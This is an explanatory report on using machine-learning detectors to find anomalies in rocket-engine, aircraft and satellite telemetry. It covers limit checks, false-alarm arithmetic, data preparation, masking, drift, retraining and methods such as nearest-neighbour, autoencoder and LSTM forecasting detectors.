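# AI anomaly detection in hardware test and flight data, and how far to trust it

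## What engineers look for in test and flight data

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a machine records or transmits about its own state, such as temperatures, pressures, electrical currents, vibration, and valve and switch settings. Rocket engines, spacecraft, aircraft and helicopters produce telemetry, and engineers read it to check whether the hardware worked as intended and is safe to use again. Each quantity measured over time is a channel, which many engineers call a "parameter".

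For a long time, the only automatic checks on test and flight data were fixed rules, such as an alarm that goes off when a temperature passes a set value. Engineers now also use machine-learning detectors, which learn from past recordings how a machine normally behaves and score each new stretch of data by how unusual it is. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector flags the data, and engineers have to work out what the flag means, using review habits much older than the detectors.

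### What the sensors record

Engine firings produce the densest data. According to NASA, the RS-25, the main engine of the Space Launch System moon rocket, can feed up to 256 fast channels and 512 slow ones on the test stand at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. Each fast channel takes 102,400 readings a second, and each slow one takes 250. A 500-second firing with every channel running yields 13.17 billion data points, almost all from the fast channels, which are quick enough to capture vibration.

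Flight tests vary more in how many parameters they record. Aerospace Testing International's *Where data is king* quotes a Boeing instrumentation architect as saying that a large test has up to 5,000 analog and 250,000 digital parameters, and a quick one has 10. GE equipped a Boeing 747 to carry engines under test, with about 1,700 instruments and sensors that send data to screens on board.

In routine service the data arrive more slowly but keep coming for years. Many helicopters carry a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS), which records vibration and usage flight after flight. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025), from the German Space Operations Center, reports that each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which map the Earth's gravity, monitors about 80,000 housekeeping parameters. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly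 Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) provides 76 channels covering 14 years of one satellite mission. These hold about 775 million data points, a seventeenth of what one RS-25 firing can produce in eight minutes.

### The ordinary data review

For *Post-Fire Diagnostic System for the SSME*, De Hoff and Gage (1991) interviewed and observed the people at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center who reviewed firings of the Space Shuttle main engine, the first version of the RS-25. Engineers had to review the data from earlier tests before anyone ran a new one, and they often had 24 hours to do it. Contractors spent four or five hours of that time turning the recordings into a book of about 300 plots. Specialists in turbomachinery, dynamics, combustion devices and overall engine systems then read the plots by eye. They first picked out likely sensor failures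 and checked them with the instrumentation staff, and they consulted one another about any trace that looked odd. A team from the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, assessed the same data independently. Anything unusual or outside specification went into a formal report, which both sides discussed before the next firing.

The review process was weak at comparing a test with earlier runs. The standard plots showed at most two previous tests, so engineers relied on memory for anything older. One engineer said, "I remember something like this happened about nine months ago," which started a search through old summary books. In another case, the pressure in a cavity around the combustion chamber's cooling channels rose over three successive firings, a strong sign of a leak. The engineers plotted the trend only after the third firing, when the reading was high enough for someone to notice by eye.

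Marshall's engineers now have much better access to data from past firings. Hunter, in *Assessing Engine Hot Fire Data for Human Spaceflight Applications*, describes software that searches the records of more than 1,000 firings for comparable conditions. For an engine with enough history, it also computes the minimum, maximum, average and standard deviation of each channel through a chosen phase, such as start or shutdown, and engineers can plot a new firing over the resulting band. The software relies on record-keeping and statistics, not machine learning, and Hunter still treats the whole assessment as depending on a person looking at a plot. Such bands can also miss faults. De Hoff and Gage knew of Shuttle engine faults in which the readings stayed within two standard deviations of the average, including oscillations on the fuel side during shutdown.

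The review ends with a disposition, the recorded engineering decision on the findings. Engineers can explain the finding and accept the hardware as it is, repair it, retest it, or reject it. For example, technicians removed RS-25 engine 2063 from its rocket stage and replaced an actuator that controls propellant flow. NASA requires a new firing after any significant repair, so the Stennis team ran the engine for 300 seconds in January 2026 before clearing it for reinstallation (Cosmos Observatory, 2026). Accepting hardware with a known anomaly requires more justification. Since the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA engineers have had to address seven points to do so, including a physical understanding of the cause, a worst case, and a final assessment based on data and analysis instead of "gut feel or expert opinion".

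### Limit checks and what gets past them

The most common automatic aid is the limit check, a rule that alerts engineers when a channel leaves a preset range. Operators usually set two ranges, one inside the other. Crossing the inner (soft) limit produces a warning, and crossing the outer (hard) limit produces an alarm that demands attention. Engineers call a limit a redline if crossing it shuts the machine down. Limits can also change with the operating mode, because a reading that is normal at full thrust may indicate a problem while the engine is still chilling down.

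*Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) describes a fault that limit checks missed for two months on XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope in orbit. For ten years a thermostat had let a tank warm and cool in the same regular cycle. In mid-May 2009 the temperature at which it switched off began to fall, narrowing the cycle until the upper and lower switching points almost met by mid-July. Every reading stayed within limits. The readings were also further from the upper limit than before, so judged by distance from that limit, the failing thermostat looked better than the healthy one. Then the thermostat stopped closing at the right temperature, and the tank cooled to almost 22 degrees without setting off an alarm. The alarm sounded on 13 July, when the tank reached 21.25 degrees, and the controllers then found the problem.

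Martínez Heras and Donati add that engineers set limits for only some channels, that the limits need revising as the spacecraft ages, and that many alarms are entirely predictable. For example, one channel, which tracks the strength of the radio link, leaves its range at the start and end of every ground-station pass. Even so, *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that limit checks were still the most widely used method in aerospace. They take almost no computation, work on nearly any channel, and raise alarms whose cause everyone understands, whereas a learned detector's alarms are somewhat harder to interpret.

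### Novelty, anomaly and fault

Martínez Heras and Donati built software that compares new data with a set of nominal data, meaning data from hardware that engineers believe was working as intended, and picks out whatever does not resemble it. They had set out to build an anomaly detector but concluded that they could not, and they called the result novelty detection. Such a tool can establish at most that, in the words of ESA's *Novelty Detection* page, "what is happening today in parameter P never happened before".

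In this report, a novelty is data that differs from the training data, whether or not anything is wrong. An anomaly is a novelty that engineers judge unexpected and in need of explanation. A fault is a physical defect or failure in the hardware or a sensor.

A lunar eclipse is the standard example of a harmless novelty. The Moon blocks the sunlight, the solar panels deliver less power, and the data look strange, although the operators knew the date in advance. *Operational Use of Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Hudgins, 2020), a presentation from the contractor General Dynamics, uses it to warn that data scientists call any unusual behaviour an "anomaly". Harmless events can greatly outnumber the real problems. In one of the missions that Kotowski and colleagues annotated, engineers marked 31 anomalies and 613 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but planned changes such as manoeuvres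 and calibrations. Some types of event can be either. A computer reset is nominal if the operators commanded it and an anomaly if nobody did, so telling the two apart takes the command log as well as the sensor data.

An anomaly can also occur without a fault. In January 2021, NASA fired the core stage of the Space Launch System for the first time, as part of its Green Run test campaign. The flight computers ended the firing after 67.2 seconds of a planned eight minutes because a reading in the hydraulic system that steers one of the engines had crossed a limit. The crews were deliberately swivelling the engines hard, which drove the reading "just below the lower limit", an official told NASASpaceflight (2021). NASA's *Green Run Update* attributes the shutdown to deliberately conservative test limits and describes the hardware as in excellent condition.

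The same firing also produced a "major component failure" reading for Engine 4, about 1.5 seconds after engine start. According to Space Today, one of the engine's four pressure sensors had failed, but the engine itself performed as expected. Anyone who took the reading literally would have looked for a fault in the engine instead of the sensor.

Anomaly detectors struggle with faults that don't make the data look unusual. A crack that affects no sensor channel gives the detector nothing to score. A defect that was already present when engineers collected the training data can also pass as normal, because the detector learned from data that included it.

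### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector's quality depends on how closely its flags match the real anomalies. In an invented example, a detector checks 10,010 stretches of data, 10 of which contain a real anomaly.

| | Real anomaly | Nominal data |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 9 (hits) | 100 (false alarms) |
| **No flag** | 1 (miss) | 9,900 (correctly left alone) |

The hit rate is the share of real anomalies that the detector flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. It is usually called recall in machine learning papers and sensitivity in medical ones. The false-alarm rate is the share of nominal cases that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real anomaly, here 9 of 109, or about 8%.

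The first two figures look respectable, but an engineer who checks the flags will find nothing wrong eleven times out of twelve, because anomalies are rare. Better scoring can't entirely remove this problem. On a satellite with 80,000 channels, each checked once a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 800 false alarms every day. In the mission with 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events, a detector that flagged all of these and nothing else would have a perfect hit rate but a precision of 5%. Hundman and colleagues recount a similar result from Shuttle mission STS-115, where two NASA tools flagged every anomaly the mission's engineers had identified, along with many harmless events.

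That example also shows that the left-hand column can be unreliable. The hit rate for STS-115 includes only anomalies that people had already found. If engineers and the software both missed an anomaly, the table counts it as nominal data that the detector correctly did not flag.

### What happens after a flag

A flag can have minor or very serious consequences, depending on the response to it. In a review after a test or on archived data, a false alarm takes up some of an engineer's time. ATHMoS, the detector at the German Space Operations Center, is used for this kind of review. It runs once a day over stored telemetry, and engineers look at the results afterwards. A miss is more serious, because the next firing or command may go ahead on hardware with a defect.

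A person in charge of live monitoring has minutes or seconds to act. During Boeing's flight tests, according to Aerospace Testing International, engineers in a telemetry room on the ground watch the aircraft's structure and systems as it flies so they can warn the crew of an unsafe condition. Anyone monitoring live has to divide their attention between the software's flags and everything else on the screens. They may also come to rely on the software instead of searching the data themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

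Nobody can review the data before an automatic shutdown. The Green Run shutdown was automatic, triggered by a fixed rule in the flight software with no machine learning involved. NASA lost most of that firing, and the stage completed its full 500 seconds only in a later test (NASASpaceflight, 2021). The limit applied only on the test stand. In flight, the rocket would have continued on its remaining hydraulic power units, since stopping the engines would be worse than the problem. An automatic shutdown can also be right, as in June 2000, when the control equipment on a Shuttle engine test commanded a shutdown during a run scheduled for 210 seconds. Inspectors then found heat damage in the high-pressure fuel turbine and found that tape left behind during assembly had contaminated the fuel system, according to a NASA lesson learned reproduced by GlobalSpec.

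### Who uses learned detectors

Satellite operators have the most extensive publicly documented use of anomaly detection. ATHMoS has been in service since 2022 on the German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, where it monitors more than 1,000 parameters. In 2025 Helmsauer and colleagues were extending it to GRACE Follow-On and preparing a version to run on board a small satellite, with launch planned for 2026. ESA's novelty detector was already checking about 2,000 XMM-Newton parameters a day in 2014.

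Industry news in 2026 relies mostly on companies' claims about themselves. The Aerospace Corporation and Google Public Sector have a proof of concept that looks for unusual patterns across satellite fleets and gathers related data for the investigator. The two organisations say operators still judge the tool's recommendations and decide what to do, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace and Google collaborate on AI for satellite operations*. Nominal, a Los Angeles company that sells software for hardware-test data, raised $80 million in March and claims users in more than 60 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hardware testing startup Nominal raises $80M at $1B valuation* (2026). These figures show demand for faster data review but are weak evidence about learned detectors, because the functions SiliconANGLE describes, such as detecting that a part runs hotter after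 a design change, could use ordinary statistics.

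## Preparing the data and defining normal behaviour

What a detector flags depends largely on how its training data are chosen and prepared. Satellite telemetry needs a lot of preparation because it arrives at uneven intervals, has gaps, and includes unlabelled past anomalies. The team behind the German detector ATHMoS has published its method for handling these problems. *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023) describes the training procedure, and Helmsauer and colleagues report what the team changed after three years of use.

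### From raw telemetry to a year of windows

ATHMoS builds a separate model for each channel, usually from one year of history so that the training data cover every season. The software first discards stretches affected by gaps, then resamples the rest by linear interpolation to produce evenly spaced readings. Without resampling, ground-station passes would weigh too heavily in any average, because satellites typically sample faster during them.

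Resampling can also erase the event that the detector is meant to find. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) resampled data from two missions in the ESA benchmark, one to a 30-second grid and the other to an 18-second grid. Each grid point took the latest reading received, so a disturbance that starts and ends between two points can vanish. To prevent this, they copied the last reading from each annotated event to the next grid point. This works on a benchmark because engineers have already marked the events, but an operator with new data doesn't know which readings to copy.

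ATHMoS next sorts the channel by type. It originally had two types, continuous (such as temperatures and voltages) and discrete (such as the on/off status of an instrument). For continuous channels, it computes a smoothed version of the data and treats the difference between the raw and smoothed data as noise.

The software then divides the data into windows of 1.5 hours, roughly one orbit for a satellite close to the Earth. Each window starts 30 minutes after the one before, so a year yields about 17,500 overlapping windows. For each window, the software computes a feature vector, a list of statistics describing the data. ATHMoS scores a new window by comparing its feature vector with the most similar ones from the training data.

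Before training, the software has to remove anomalies from a year of unlabelled data. It groups similar feature vectors and drops any behaviour that appears in less than 1% of the year's windows. That threshold is about 175 windows, or three and a half days. The rule relies on faults being rare and brief, so a fault that went uncorrected for a week can remain in the training data as normal behaviour. The rule also removes a harmless operation that takes a few hours once a year, so the detector is likely to flag that operation the next time it happens.

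### False flags caused by the preparation itself

ATHMoS originally smoothed its data with a Fourier transform, which represents a stretch of data as a sum of waves. This preserves a signal's main frequencies well, but it treats the stretch as if it repeated end to end. If the stretch stops partway through a cycle, the last reading doesn't match the first, and smoothing turns this artificial jump into ripples near both ends. The ripples hardly matter on a noisy channel. But on a nearly noise-free one, such as the satellite's position, the raw and smoothed data should be nearly identical, so the ripples stood out and ATHMoS flagged the edges.

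The team tried loading extra data on each side and trimming it off after smoothing, which helped but didn't solve the problem. Fourier smoothing also spread real novelties out in time. When the team inserted artificial anomalies into the data, ATHMoS flagged far too long a period around each one.

The team then switched to Savitzky-Golay filtering, which fits a simple curve to a short run of neighbouring readings and takes the curve's middle value as the smoothed reading. A jump can then distort only the readings close to it, and trimming the edges removes most of the remaining distortion. Helmsauer and colleagues report that the change almost eliminated false flags at the edges and narrowed the flagged periods, without harming detection on noisy channels.

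A counter, such as a running total of commands received, climbs over time and may reset to zero. ATHMoS had classed counters as continuous because they take many values within a window, and smoothing them gave misleading results at the edges. A counter's level is also a poor indicator of hardware health, since engineers expect it to reach new highs. The team therefore made counters a separate channel type, which the software doesn't smooth. Its features are the smallest and largest steps between consecutive readings and how long the value stays constant. In tests with artificial anomalies, these features revealed unexpected jumps and changes in slope. Total fuel consumption should never fall, but sensor noise makes the reading fluctuate slightly, so for such channels the software uses percentiles of the step sizes instead of the smallest and largest steps.

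Discrete channels produced more false flags than continuous ones. Many discrete channels are unrelated to the 90-minute orbit, so a routine change of state can look strange in a short window. In 2025 the team planned to give these channels 24-hour windows, moved in 8-hour steps.

### Masking known operations

Operators often mask commanded operations, telling the detector to ignore certain data for a set period so that it doesn't flag harmless events. *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes how EUMETSAT, Europe's weather-satellite operator, does this on its Sentinel-3 Earth-observation satellites.

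With one kind of mask, engineers name a channel as the "influencer" of others, and when the detector flags the influencer, it skips the channels that depend on it. This is useful because one change can affect the whole satellite. Sentinel-3 carries an infrared instrument that has to stay very cold. When its cooling stops, temperatures shift across the spacecraft and some heaters respond. Gas escaping from the warming instrument also pushes on the satellite enough to change the speed of its reaction wheels, which control where it points. If the detector flagged all of these changes separately, engineers could overlook the flag that would lead them to the cooler.

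Another kind of mask uses the operations schedule. When engineers put Sentinel-3's ocean and land camera on standby, its fine temperature control switches off. Afterwards, its mode reading returns to normal long before its temperatures settle. EUMETSAT's software therefore reads the mask's start and end times from the team's scheduling tool, where engineers can extend the period to cover the recovery.

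A mask can hide a fault that occurs during the operation. Manoeuvres and mode changes stress hardware, and some faults are visible only then. On Sentinel-3A, for example, the rotations for a routine calibration moved a loose temperature sensor further out of place.

Masking known operations can hide a fault. *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (Engelstad, Darr and colleagues, 2026) describes an Aerospace Corporation simulation of a ground system that pressurises a rocket's propellant tank before launch. In one simulated run, two valves were slow to open throughout, but the readings left their normal range only when the valves moved, during a valve test and the final pressurisation. Those phases filled the last 150 seconds of the 1,250-second run. An engineer who masked them would have removed all the evidence of the fault.

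Engelstad and colleagues didn't mask the valve movements. Their statistical check compares each part of a run with the same part of many nominal runs, so it has a reference for how the pressure should respond when a valve opens. This works only if the operation follows much the same timetable each time. Otherwise, engineers can still keep the masked data visible. EUMETSAT has tried plots that show masked points in grey, and its reports on possible debris impacts list the events the software masked.

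### New hardware with little history

A new satellite doesn't have a year of telemetry for a model to learn from, and a new rocket may have only a few test firings. Engineers can instead use "family data", the aerospace term for records from ground tests, earlier flights and other units of the same design. Engelstad and colleagues warn that this approach relies heavily on engineering judgement and is more error-prone for new launch vehicles.

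Manufacturing tolerances make sister units differ, for instance in how quickly a valve opens, so a detector trained on one unit may flag harmless differences in the next. Pooling data from several units reduces these false alarms, but it also widens the normal range and can hide small faults. A defect that every unit shares will look normal. Data from a different kind of spacecraft are an even less reliable guide to normal behaviour. Alcarria and colleagues compared two ESA missions and found that the average spread of the channels relative to their mean was about ten times as large in one as in the other. They used a different kind of detector for each mission.

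Ground tests can also differ from flight. *Assessment of simulation-based data augmentation technique by Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamato, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) concerns the propulsion system of a Japanese spacecraft meant to collect a sample from Phobos, a moon of Mars. The flight version has 20 small thrusters, but the ground firing included only 10, and some of the valves led to large tanks instead of combustion chambers.

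The Japanese team used a physics model to make up for the lack of data. The model predicts how the pressure in the fuel lines responds when valves open and close. A failed valve changes the frequency of the pressure oscillations. The team identified five uncertain inputs, including valve timing, tank pressure and the size of gas bubbles trapped in the lines, and ran the model 1,024 times with different combinations of values for them. In 95% of the runs, the main oscillation frequency was between 29.09 and 31.15 hertz.

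Hamato and colleagues compared these results with the one real firing they had for the same operation. They estimated the model's error at 1.29 hertz from the mismatch and widened the normal range to 27.79–32.45 hertz. The new range is more than twice as wide as the old one, so it should produce fewer false alarms but is also more likely to miss a faulty valve. A single firing is weak evidence for the size of the error. The comparison also wasn't fully independent, because the team had estimated the bubble sizes by fitting the model to test results.

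The simulated pressures were also too low while the valves were closed. The team had taken its range of tank pressures from a whole day of testing, during which the pressure gradually fell. The real firing was the first of the day, when the pressure was still high. A detector trained on these simulations might have flagged a healthy system because of that higher pressure.

Simulations can also supply examples of faults, which are even scarcer than nominal data. *Machine-Learning and Physics-Based Tool for Anomaly Identification in Propulsion Systems*, published by the Aerospace Corporation group in 2024, describes a neural network trained on simulated faults. On a small simulated system, the network's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, was 0.967 out of 1. For the 2026 study, Engelstad and colleagues simulated 15,000 runs of a more realistic system with seven sensors and 24 types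 of fault, and the score fell to 0.70.

Many training labels were misleading. For two fault types, about 40% of the simulated leaks were too small for either statistics or a human observer to detect. Other faults had effects that continued after the fault ended. In one run, a valve stuck open for 1.23 seconds and left the pressure too high for the rest of the simulation, although the label marked the fault as over. The team made the leaks large enough to detect and used its statistical check to relabel the data by whether the readings looked abnormal. This raised the hit rate from 67% to 82% and slightly improved precision.

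Part of that gain may come from an easier test, because the relabelling changed the test's correct answers as well as the training data. The relabelling also meant that the network never learned to recognise leaks below the detectable size, so a run without flags can't rule them out. The test runs came from the same simulator as the training runs, so the scores don't show how well the network would perform on real hardware.

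EUMETSAT used a much simpler simulation to reduce false flags on a regulated voltage. Its detector summarises each orbit by the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of a channel. In one week of about 100 orbits it flagged 43, mostly because the readings were a single step (0.25 millivolts) lower for about 4% of each orbit. Trollope and colleagues simulated a week of readings with this shift and found that adding them to the training data would leave only four flags. However, they had adjusted the simulation until it matched the flagged data, so the result doesn't show that the voltage was healthy. Engineers who knew the channel had judged that it was, and the simulated data was a way to build their judgement into the detector.

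### Drift and de-trending

Even good training data becomes misleading through drift, a gradual change in nominal behaviour caused by ageing, seasons or new operating conditions. Trollope and colleagues followed one temperature on Sentinel-3 for eight years. It varies with each 101-minute orbit, the Earth's rotation and the seasons. It also rises over the years as the satellite's reflective surfaces age, though the 11-year solar cycle has recently lowered it. Even after four years of flight, much of the later data would still fall outside the range already seen.

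Engineers understand these effects well enough to correct for some of them. In a first trial, the EUMETSAT team estimated the ageing trend and adjusted the temperatures for the time between the training and test data. EUMETSAT's detector grades outliers by severity, from yellow through orange to red.

| | Before de-trending | After de-trending |
|---|---|---|
| **Nominal** | 0 | 4,737 |
| **Yellow** | 2 | 457 |
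| **Orange** | 1,229 | 3 |
| **Red** | 3,967 | 1 |
| **All outliers** | 5,198 (100%) | 461 (8.87%) |

Before the correction, every point was an outlier, so the flags were useless. Afterwards, only the red point would have led to the channel being reported to the engineers, because the other outliers were too few to reach the reporting thresholds.

The team expected this simple correction to be inadequate for long-term use on most channels, so it also fitted a fuller formula:

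temperature ≈ A·t^(1/a) + B·sin(2πt/P₁ + d₁) + C·sin(2πt/P₂ + d₂) + i

Here t is time. The first term describes warming due to ageing, which slows over the years if a is greater than 1. The two sine terms describe the annual and solar cycles, with periods P₁ and P₂, and i is a constant. The team trained the detector on data from 2017 and tested it on data from the first three months of 2024. The detector classed all 1,290 test points as red without the correction but only one with it, which the team confirmed was a real detection.

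The second result probably overstates how well the method would work on future data. The team appears to have fitted the formula to the whole record, including 2024, whereas an operator in 2017 would have had to predict the later temperatures. The record is also shorter than one solar cycle.

De-trending can also hide a fault. If a radiator slowly loses its ability to shed heat, the satellite warms gradually, much as it does through normal ageing. Software that estimates the ageing trend from the same data may subtract the fault along with it. The formula for ageing and yearly cycles offers some protection, because it can't easily match warming that speeds up or a change that develops over a few weeks. The thermostat on XMM-Newton failed over two months, much too quickly for the formula to fit. Letting the software fit any smooth trend would remove that protection.

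### Frozen models, retraining and relabelling

Operators can leave a model unchanged, retrain it automatically, or have engineers decide which new data to treat as normal. A developing fault can go unnoticed with any of these approaches.

A frozen model can't learn to treat a fault that starts after training as normal. It also gives engineers a fixed reference for measuring slow change. On one Sentinel-3 channel with no visible change, the detector's score rose steadily for two weeks until it crossed the threshold. Trollope and colleagues suggest using the slope of such scores to plan when to retrain. But a frozen model still can't detect any fault that was already developing during the training period. As the data drifts, the model also raises more and more flags, and engineers may stop reading them or remove the channel from monitoring. They would then miss a later fault on that channel,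 even though the model had learned nothing wrong.

Automatic retraining adapts a detector to drift, but it can also adapt it to damage. The detector that Alcarria and colleagues built trains on one month of data, checks the next month and then repeats the cycle. It filters out extreme values before training, but a moderate fault that lasts for a month can stay in the training data and be treated as normal the next month. The detector found 41% of the events in one mission and 62% in the other. The team didn't compare it with a version that wasn't retrained, so it's unclear how many of the misses came from retraining.

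ATHMoS reduces the risk by running two models, one covering the past year and updated weekly, the other covering the past month and updated daily. If a window is highly unusual under the yearly model but normal under the monthly one, Schlag and colleagues label it "trending" instead of giving it high priority. Normal ageing can produce this pattern, but so can a fault that develops slowly enough for the monthly model to learn it.

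The later effect of such windows depends on which data the software leaves out of retraining. In 2023 Schlag and colleagues wrote that the yearly model learned only from data that ATHMoS had not flagged as anomalous. In 2025 Helmsauer and colleagues wrote that the software excluded high-priority anomalies. If the second description is right, trending windows can enter the yearly model's training data too, and after enough weeks both models could classify a slow fault as normal.

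An ATHMoS user can manually relabel a flagged period as nominal. After a manual check, the data go into the monthly model the following night and the yearly model the following weekend. A few relabelled examples may not change the model, so the team was developing software to suppress new flags that closely resemble them. This would save work, but it would also extend one wrong decision to every similar flag that followed. Such mistakes are easy to make when a fault looks like ageing. Trollope and colleagues believe that engineers would probably have added the early readings from Sentinel-3A's loose temperature sensor to the training data. The ATHMoS team also planned to let engineers mark supposedly nominal data as anomalous and keep them out of later training.

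Engineers could catch some of these errors by running a frozen model alongside the retrained one. If the retrained model had learned to treat a fault as normal, the frozen model would still give it a high anomaly score, as long as the fault began after the frozen model's training period. The two ATHMoS models provide only part of this protection, because the training data for both shifts to later periods over time.

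### Records when a model changes

A change in the model can look like a change in the hardware. When EUMETSAT's team adjusted one of its detectors, both the scores and the alarm thresholds jumped. The team could recognise the cause because it had stored the threshold alongside each score. At first, each new report replaced the last, but the team found that it needed the old ones for comparison. Trollope and colleagues advise changing the settings as rarely as possible and running the old telemetry through the new version after each change, although the rerun takes a lot of time and computing power.

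To explain an old flag, engineers need the scores and thresholds, the model version, the dates it was in use, and the settings for resampling, smoothing and windows. They also need each channel's training period, because these periods can differ. At EUMETSAT, some training sets covered the seasons poorly, which may explain why outliers clustered at certain times of year. The record should also list the masks and every relabelled period, with the approver's name and the reason. If a period later turns out to contain a fault, engineers can find every model trained on it. ATHMoS updates its two models more than 400 times a year for each channel, so the software has to keep these records automatically.

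Before a larger change, engineers also need to know how the new version's flags differ from the old one's. The ATHMoS team tests new settings automatically on real and artificial data. In 2025 it was planning to run new versions in parallel with the operational one across all channels, and to keep the old version as a backup after switching.

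## Choosing a detection method

A detector turns each stretch of data into a score. Most telemetry detectors calculate one of five things: the distance to similar past data, the error in rebuilding the data from a compressed version, the error in forecasting the next reading, the difference from a physics model, or a probability learned from labelled faults. Each is sensitive to some faults but barely detects others. Language models are newer and are used mostly to investigate flags.

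### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector stores summaries of nominal data and measures how far each new summary lies from the most similar ones. ATHMoS works this way with its feature vectors, and one of EUMETSAT's detectors does so with its four statistics per orbit. A common score is the average distance to the k closest training points:

score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

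With only two statistics, a mean m and a spread s, the distance to a training point (mᵢ, sᵢ) is √((m − mᵢ)² + (s − sᵢ)²). Engineers first put the statistics on a common scale, because otherwise the one with the largest numbers would dominate the distance.

Suppose the training data contain four orbits, with (mean, spread) values of (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). Let k be 2 and the alarm threshold 0.2. A new orbit at (0.05, 0.05) lies about 0.07 from all four points, so it scores 0.07 and passes. An orbit at (0.05, 0.6) has a normal mean but far too large a spread. Its two nearest neighbours, (0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), are each about 0.50 away, so it scores 0.50 and the detector flags it.

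The choice of k affects how well the detector works when its training data contains faults. If the training set had included one faulty orbit at (0.05, 0.6), a repeat of the fault would have distances of 0 and 0.50, and its score of 0.25 would still exceed the threshold. With two such orbits, the repeat would score zero. EUMETSAT used a k of 20 when it searched several years of data for debris impacts.

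Nearest-neighbour detection suits faults that produce new values or combinations of values, and it needs no examples of faults. It misses a sudden jump to a value that is normal in another season. Suppose the four training orbits come from winter, and engineers add four summer orbits with the same spreads but means higher by 1. If a fault then makes the mean jump to 1.05 one winter day, the orbit at (1.05, 0.05) lies 0.07 from the summer points and passes, because the detector isn't given the date.

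Trollope and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a fifth statistic, the change in the mean since the previous orbit. In the example, the mean hardly changes between nominal orbits but jumps by 1 when the fault occurs, which raises the score to about 1. This catches only the jump itself, because if the mean then stays at 1.05, the change returns to zero and later orbits pass. In EUMETSAT's trial, the extra statistic made the detector much more sensitive but also caused it to flag more harmless behaviour, so the team left it switched off.

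Summary statistics also discard the order of the readings. A heater that switches on at the wrong point in the orbit but stays on for the usual time could leave all four statistics unchanged.

### Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Engineers train it on nominal data, so it learns to rebuild normal behaviour accurately and usually does worse on anything else. EUMETSAT's version takes the same four statistics per orbit, and its score is the average error:

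score = (|x₁ − x̂₁| + |x₂ − x̂₂| + … + |xₙ − x̂ₙ|) / n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and x̂₁ to x̂ₙ are the rebuilt values.

Autoencoders are useful when a fault breaks the relationship between channels. A pump's motor current normally rises with the pump's speed. If the current rises and the speed doesn't, an autoencoder that receives both channels can produce a large reconstruction error even though each reading is within its usual range. If the anomaly score is the average error across all channels, it can hide a fault that affects only a few of them. With 100 channels, an error of 1 in a single channel adds only 0.01 to the score.

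EUMETSAT's autoencoder sets its threshold during training, on the assumption that 99.7% of the training data are regular and 0.3% are novel. Engineers therefore don't have to choose a threshold for every channel, but the method works best when the data cluster around one central value. According to Trollope and colleagues, the autoencoder's error behaves like a distance from the centre of the training data. In the example with winter and summer orbits, the centre is (0.55, 0.05), and no nominal orbit came near it. A detector that measured distance from the centre would give an orbit there a score of zero, while the nearest-neighbour detector would give it 0.45 and flag it. For channels that switch between states, the EUMETSAT team suggests splitting the data by state and adding a little artificial noise where the readings hardly vary, though this slightly reduces accuracy.

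Using the largest individual error to find the faulty channel can fail badly. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 215 recordings of a cloud storage system with 171 channels, where the researchers had deliberately caused faults, for example by disconnecting disks. They ranked the channels by their contribution to the anomaly score for three of the best detectors, which used reconstruction, forecasting and clustering. The rankings were close to random. They were worst for disk failures, where the search was hardest because only 4 to 12 channels were affected on average. Storage software differs from flight hardware, but the test shows that a detector can recognize an anomaly without identifying the channels responsible.

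### Forecasting error

A forecasting detector predicts the next reading from recent ones and scores the difference. The best-known example for spacecraft is Telemanom, which Hundman and colleagues published in 2018. It uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network that carries information forward from earlier readings. Each channel has its own network, because LSTMs struggle to predict many channels at once and because engineers can then trace a flag to a specific channel. The inputs are the channel's recent readings and a simple record of commands, which covers the module involved and whether a command was sent or received. The error at each step is:

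e = |y − ŷ|

Here y is the actual reading and ŷ is the forecast. Abrupt but normal changes often cause brief spikes in the error, so the software smooths the errors over time. It then calculates a threshold, ε = μ + zσ, from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the recent smoothed errors. The software selects z automatically, usually from values between 2 and 10. Each run of errors above the threshold receives a severity score:

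severity = (largest smoothed error − ε) / (μ + σ)

For example, if μ is 0.02, σ is 0.01 and z is 3, the threshold is 0.05. A run that peaks at 0.11 has a severity of 2.

Forecasting suits sudden changes and timing faults. It would catch the winter jump in the earlier example because the forecast would be close to the last winter reading, giving an error of about 1. It is weak on slow drift. Each forecast starts from the latest readings, which already include the drift, so the error stays small at every step.

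A detector that reads only one channel can also miss a frozen sensor. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection in Aerospace Software* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on simulated faults in a spacecraft's gyroscopes and star sensors, which measure its rotation and orientation. One detector, a trained forecaster called GCAD, had an F1 score of zero on frozen readings when it received a single channel, and 0.86 or higher when it received several. This is probably because "no change" is an accurate forecast for a frozen channel, while other channels can show that the reading should be changing.

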